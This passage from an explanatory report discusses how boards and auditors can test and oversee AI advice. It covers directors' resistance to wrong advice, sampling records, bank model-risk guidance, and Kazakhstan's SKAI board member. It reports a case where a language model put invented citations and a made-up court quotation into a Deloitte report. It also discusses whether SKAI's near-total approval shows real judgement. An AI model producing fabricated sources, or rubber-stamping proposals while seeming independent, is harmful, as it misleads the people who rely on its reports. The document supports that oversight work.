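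The gain also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right in only 20 of the 40 cases and the board responded to its advice at the same rates, the board would have 28 correct answers before the advice, 26 after it, and about 25 if the advice came with explanations. At these rates, explanations raise the score only if the AI is right more than 60% of the time.

Forty cases are too few to measure resistance, because only eight of them count. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range for the true rate:

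( p + z²/2n ± z × √[ p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ] ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The range is roughly 22% to 78% for four out of eight, and about 14% to 69% for three out of eight. These ranges overlap so much that the secretary can't tell whether explanations changed anything.

To reliably detect a fall from 50% to 37.5%, she would need about 240 relevant cases with explanations and 240 without, which would take roughly 1,200 practice deals of each kind. No board will do that, but a supplier could pool results from 30 or more boards. Even the rise from 26 to 31 is uncertain. The advice corrected nine answers and made four right answers wrong. If it were equally likely to do either, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four.

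The test may also overestimate how well the board resists bad advice. The directors have to answer before they see the advice, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and this step is a form of cognitive forcing. If they skip it at ordinary meetings, they may resist bad advice less often.

### Why real votes cannot supply these figures

A manufacturer that considers one acquisition a year would take 40 years to collect 40 cases. On the figures above, about one case every five years would count towards the resistance rate. Each outcome would also take years to emerge, and by then the company would probably have replaced the AI system and several directors.

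Even a board that waited would see a distorted sample. If the AI wrongly recommends buying a rival and the board refuses, the secretary wants to count that as resistance, but the company never learns that the advice was wrong because it never makes the purchase. If the board accepts the advice, the company sees the purchase fail. The company's records of wrong purchase recommendations would therefore include only the ones the board approved, and the board's resistance rate would appear to be zero.

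### Practice cases, planted errors and question logs

Practice cases drawn from past deals avoid the wait for outcomes, but a director can judge a deal well and still be marked wrong because it happened to fail. Past deals also leave out every purchase that a board refused. If the deals were public, a language model may have read about their outcomes in its training data and would look more accurate than it will be on a new deal. A set of 40 cases in which the finance team's model is right 30 times would also overstate its accuracy, because it was right on 27 of its 40 clearest test forecasts (13 of the 20 low ones and 14 of the 20 high ones). Forty cases would take ten hours at 15 minutes each, and directors would have nothing at stake.

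The secretary can test directors by planting errors in an AI summary, because she then knows the right answer. She takes an old board pack, removes a lawsuit from its AI summary or drops a condition from a savings estimate, and counts how many directors notice. She should mix in accurate summaries so that a director who objects to everything doesn't score well. The main weakness is that people who know they are being tested search harder than usual. A test can also cover too few kinds of error. Every AI error in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues came from misidentifying an ingredient, and a board that practises only on wrong figures may learn little about noticing omissions. Reusing mistakes that staff found in earlier summaries makes the test more realistic.

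Planting an error in the papers for a real decision is too dangerous, even though directors would not know they were being tested. A director might rely on the false statement outside the meeting or vote before the secretary corrects it. Directors might also start to dismiss real errors as tests.

Logs of the questions directors ask and the pages they open come from real decisions and take no extra time. But a director can open a page without reading it, and one good question about the lawsuit matters more than ten about formatting. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources, even though they seldom opened one. A log of clicks would have missed most of that benefit. Directors may also ask more questions for show if they know someone is counting.

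The secretary can still use a log to check narrow facts, such as whether anybody asked about the lawsuit before the vote. The log is more useful when compared with the directors' recorded first views. Suppose over several years directors at first disagreed with the AI's advice 20 times and changed their votes to match it 19 times. The secretary wouldn't know how often the advice was right, but unless it was almost always right in those cases, the directors must have accepted some bad advice.

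## Auditing a boardroom AI system independently

The manufacturer's own staff tested the AI's advice and kept the records, and some of them report to managers who want the purchase. The board therefore also needs a check by someone with no stake in the result. Banks have long experience with such checks because they use models to approve loans and measure risk, and bank regulators have set out what a good check requires.

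### What bank supervisors mean by "effective challenge"

The best-known guidance is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. This depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The analyst who checked the manufacturer's forecast may be competent, but if the finance director sets her pay, she has a reason to keep quiet. If nobody has to act on her list of missing facts, the lawsuit can still be left out of the summary.

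The supervisors also observed that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that favours them. The deal team would probably have questioned every assumption if the manufacturer's model had given 40%, but it has little reason to do so at 68%.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and a third supervisor, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old version. The new guidance still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and standing within the organisation, but it puts less weight on separation. SR 11-7 held that challengers have stronger incentives when they are more separate from developers. Under the 2026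 text, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's organisational structure. The manufacturer should still keep the two groups apart, because directors can read an organisation chart far more easily than they can judge a statistical review, although a separate department adds nothing if it never runs the model.

The new guidance is not enforceable, and the supervisors expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. If the manufacturer were a large bank, the guidance would cover the model that produced the 68% figure but not the language model's summary.

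The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said supervisors would ask for information on banks' use of these systems. In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave bank examiners a framework for assessing generative AI and agents. (The US government now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call AI.) According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework creates no new requirements but points banks towards testing their controls and keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the ability to explain or trace outputs among the factors examiners may consider.

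Under the framework, controls may increase with the harm a failure could do, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple program that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. A board should apply the principle but be careful with the example, because a language model that summarises a €40 million purchase is only drafting, yet the harm could be large if directors read nothing else.

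The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved it, but it doesn't give that person's name, which an auditor would want.

### Who can do the checking

Several groups could check the manufacturer's system, and each has a different weakness:

| Checker | What they can do well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model validators | Test the data, assumptions and forecasts before the board uses them | They may report to the same executive as the model's builders |
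| Internal audit | Check whether staff followed the company's policy and whether the validation was rigorous | They may lack AI expertise |
| Outside assurers | Give an opinion that managers cannot overrule | They examine only what the contract covers, and they want to be rehired |
| The supplier | Explain version changes and run tests that need access to the model | It profits if the system looks good |
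| The deal team | Explain the assumptions behind the estimate | It wants the purchase |

Under the 2026 guidance, internal auditors would evaluate whether the company manages its models rigorously and whether staff follow the policies, but would generally not repeat the validators' tests. The IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, also gives them a key role in assessing the whole framework for managing models.

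An auditor should question both the supplier and the deal team, since both have useful knowledge, but neither should be the only checker. The Federal Reserve and its partners say that having internal or outside parties validate suppliers' products is an important part of managing model risk, even though a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods. A supplier's tests on other customers' documents also can't show whether its model finds a lawsuit on page 312 of this board pack.

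The manufacturer could have validators outside the deal team test both systems before the vote, then have internal audit review their work. An outside assurer would be worth the cost for the largest decisions, or if nobody in internal audit understands language models. All of them should report to the audit committee, the non-executive directors who oversee the company's accounts and audits. Otherwise their findings would reach the board through the finance director, who is presenting the advice.

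### What a certificate or a board's declaration covers

Suppliers may offer a certificate as evidence of an independent check. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. An outside body can audit an organisation against the standard and certify it for a stated scope.

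If the manufacturer's supplier holds this certificate, an outsider has examined how the supplier assesses risks, handles faults and reviews its own work. The certificate doesn't establish whether the summary is accurate or complete, whether the model's stated reasons are faithful, or whether the manufacturer's staff asked a fair question. The directors should also read the certificate's scope, because it may not cover the product they use.

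Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, the board should monitor the company's risk management and internal controls and review them at least once a year. In the annual report, the board should declare whether the material controls were effective on the balance sheet date, and describe any that were not and what it is doing about them. A company may depart from the provision if it explains why.

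The declaration covers checks on AI summaries only if the board considers those checks material. The Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the Code, mentions AI in its guidance on technology risks but leaves that decision to the board. The Code does not require an outside auditor to confirm the declaration. The declaration also concerns a single date. If a British company's check on summaries failed in June, when the board approved a purchase, but worked again by 31 December, the board could truthfully declare the control effective at the year end.

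### Listing the uses and drawing a sample

In Birchall's article, Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, asks how anyone can test whether an algorithm's answer is right. Nobody can test whether a single forecast is right until the outcome is known. But an auditor can test whether the company knows where it uses AI, whether its records are complete, whether the sources support the advice, and whether repeating the earlier tests gives the same results.

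She starts with a list of every AI output that bore on a board decision during the year. She can't rely on the managers' list alone. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that state examiners may ask even an institution that reports no AI for its software inventories and recent platform changes, because a supplier may have added AI in a routine update or employees may be using unapproved tools. At the manufacturer, the auditor compares the list with software invoices and the supplier's count of requests. She also picks some board papers at random and asks the writers whether they used AI, because sampling only from the list would not reveal uses missing from it.

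Suppose the finished list has 252 outputs. Twelve of them, including the 68% and the summary of the purchase, concern the board's largest decisions. She checks all twelve, because a random sample of 60 from the whole list would include any particular one less than a quarter of the time. She then draws 60 of the other 240 with a random number generator, so that nobody can steer her towards the tidiest files.

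For each output, she looks for gaps, meaning anything missing that the company's policy required staff to record, such as the wording of the request. She finds none in the 60. If the true share of records with gaps is p, the chance of drawing 60 complete records is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest rate that she can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

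A perfect result therefore still allows almost one record in 20 to have a gap. The same calculation gives these limits for other results:

| Records checked | Gaps found | Highest gap rate she cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 149 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

These figures assume a very long list. Because she checked a quarter of a short one, she can rule out a slightly lower rate of gaps. If ten of the 240 records had gaps, she would still have about a 5% chance of missing them all, so she can rule out eleven or more, which leaves at most ten, or 4.2% of the records.

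The calculation also assumes that she notices every gap in the records she opens. If she misses one in five, the limit rises from 4.9% to 6.1%. A complete record may still contain bad advice, so she has to examine the content too.

### Tracing the advice to its sources and to the minutes

The auditor looks up the source of each statement in the sampled advice. If the summary cites the board pack for the rival's sales growth, she finds the page, then the spreadsheet or contract the figure came from.

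In 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, exposed serious errors in a report by Deloitte's Australian firm. The Australian government had commissioned the report, for about A$440,000, to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Rudge noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed in the new version that it had used a language model, and refunded part of its fee.

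Anyone who had looked up those references could have found the problem. But tracing references could not show whether the report's conclusions were right, and the government department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

The case is also a warning about outside assurers, because the government had hired Deloitte to provide independent assurance. The manufacturer should ask any outside auditor how it uses AI and who checks its references.

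The auditor then traces the advice through to the decision. For the purchase, she uses the fingerprints in the audit trail to compare the text the finance director approved with the text the directors opened. Next, she checks the minutes for any question about the lawsuit and the answer given. If the minutes record only that the board "noted the analysis", she can't tell whether anyone raised the lawsuit, and she should report that the evidence is missing rather than that the directors failed to ask.

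The auditor also works backwards from a few decisions in the minutes to find the AI advice that preceded them. If the audit trail contains none, the board may have decided without AI, or the trail may be incomplete, so she asks the people who wrote the board papers.

### Repeating the tests and reporting exceptions

The auditor should repeat the explanation tests herself, because the analyst's results contain only what the analyst wrote down. She reruns the stored predictive model and repeats the attribution with a second comparison group. For the summary, she lists the material facts herself before she sees the analyst's list of 50.

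She then repeats the original request 20 times. Suppose the model recommends approval in 11 runs, compared with 19 when the analyst tested it. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would appear in fewer than one in 100 such comparisons. The supplier may have changed the model, or the company may have recorded the request wrongly. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, under the OCC's framework, a one-off validation may not be enough for systems that change through updates or prompts. The manufacturer should therefore repeat the main tests whenever the supplier changes the version, without waiting for the yearly audit.

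Anything that departs from the company's policy, or that the sources don't support, is an exception. The auditor should describe each one separately, because an overall pass rate can hide the only one that matters. Her report might include these invented examples:

| Exception | Could it have affected the vote? | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| The first summary left out the €5 million lawsuit | Yes, because it raises the possible cost of the deal | Finance director |
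| A manager changed a sentence after the finance director had approved the text | It depends on the sentence | Company secretary |
| A director used a private chatbot and kept no record | Nobody can tell | Chair |

The audit committee should receive the auditor's report at the same time as the managers. Managers can add a reply but should not edit the findings. If the committee decides to leave a problem unresolved, the minutes should give the reason. Without these steps, even a skilled, independent auditor could have no influence.

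In October 2026, Reuters reported that American bank supervisors were asking banks whether they could track and audit the decisions of AI agents (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

### What outsiders can establish about SKAI

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board in October 2025. An outsider can use the same audit questions to check the public statements about SKAI. The fund may have unpublished records, so an unanswered question does not mean that a safeguard is missing.

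Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" of the board, built on a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM. SKAI's vote extends to strategic and financial matters, according to Marabai's *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025). Ablaikhan Ospanov, Samruk-Kazyna's managing director for digitalisation, said at a briefing that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven items, and had given a conclusion on every item (reported in Russian by the Kazakh news site BAQ.KZ in *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*).

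| Audit question | What officials have disclosed | What their statements leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What material does it use? | Board documents since 2008, laws and internal rules | Which papers it receives for each vote |
| What produces its answers? | Alem LLM, on a closed network | The model version, its instructions and who can change them |
| Why did it vote as it did? | It gives a conclusion on each item | The text of those conclusions |
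| How often is it right? | A general claim of accuracy | Test results on past or new decisions |
| Who checks it? | The financial regulator has commented on its legal status | Whether an internal or outside auditor has tested it |

Even disclosed facts need follow-up. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), a release from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, says that the fund uploaded all board documents since 2008 and that SKAI "was trained accordingly". This could mean that training changed the model itself, or only that SKAI can search the documents. An auditor needs to know which, because she could remove a document from a searchable library and rerun a vote, but could not easily remove its influence from a trained model.

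The closed network protects confidential papers, but it doesn't show that the advice is independent. Ospanov said that SKAI doesn't use the open internet, while the Prime Minister's office says it can process market data in real time. Both can be true if somebody supplies the data, so an auditor would ask who selects it. The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the language model, one of the fund's own companies runs the computers, and the Prime Minister chairs the board. None of this shows that anybody influenced a vote, but a check by any of these parties would not be independent.

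An outsider can also check some of the figures from SKAI's first board meeting. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75% over nine months, to 721 billion tenge. The release gives 411 billion for the same months of 2024, which matches that increase. But the release also lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The number of contracts would have grown more than 17-fold while the number of producers fell slightly, and some of the 2024 contracts would have had to cover more than one producer. This may be a typing mistake or a change in how the fund counts contracts. To find out, an auditor would compare SKAI's original output with the fund's purchasing records.

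Samruk-Kazyna uses the name SKAI for its AI board member and, in its annual report for 2025, for a group of AI assistants in seven areas, including finance, investments, procurement and risk management. If managers prepare a proposal with these assistants and the board member then assesses it, the assistants and the board member may make the same mistake. It is not clear from the public descriptions whether they share a model. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* describes a plan for AI to take part in 70% of the fund's management decisions within two years, which could increase the overlap.

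### SKAI's legal status

Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful. An association of minority shareholders made this view public in January 2026 by publishing the regulator's reply to its enquiry. According to the Russian news agency TASS (*В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*), the regulator wrote that only a natural person may be a director of a joint-stock company, whoever owns it. The regulator added that an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility, and that the fund's governance code contained no rules on AI. The association said it had also asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment.

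SKAI nevertheless remained on the board as a pilot, according to a company filing that Birchall cited in November 2026. The public record does not make clear whether being a "pilot" changed the legal weight of its vote. *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) and *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), both notices from Kazakhstan's stock exchange (KASE), list "eight people" on the board, but that count may exclude an AI system.

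On 1 December 2026, the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek to head the fund's management board. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that President Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors and ordered a package of reforms within a month. The reforms could end the pilot, but they could also extend it, because Tokayev wants Kazakhstan to develop its own AI.

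### Why near-total agreement proves little

Ospanov said that SKAI, like the other directors, had voted in favour on practically all items. A director exercising careful, independent judgement could have that record, but so could a program that approves everything. Six meetings with three to seven items each come to between 18 and 42 votes. If there were 30 votes and only one proposal was bad, the careful director would have approved 29 and the program all 30.

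Boards often agree because managers withdraw or improve weak proposals before the meeting. SKAI may also have learned from the board's decisions since 2008 to predict approval. If the board approved almost everything in those years, a system that repeated past practice would match the human directors nearly every time.

The votes don't show who influenced whom. The human directors may have followed SKAI, SKAI may have followed the managers' papers, or they may all have reached the same view separately. An auditor would need to know when SKAI gave each conclusion, whether it had already seen management's recommendation, and whether the directors had formed a view before they read SKAI's conclusion.

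The auditor would learn more from any item that SKAI did not support than from all its approvals, because she could examine its reasons and the directors' response. She could also test SKAI on old proposals that the board rejected, after removing the documents that reveal the outcome. If SKAI had learned those outcomes in training, she would need new proposals. She could then give it two versions of a sound proposal, one with a serious flaw added, such as a large undisclosed debt. If SKAI approved both, its agreement with the board would not be evidence of judgement.
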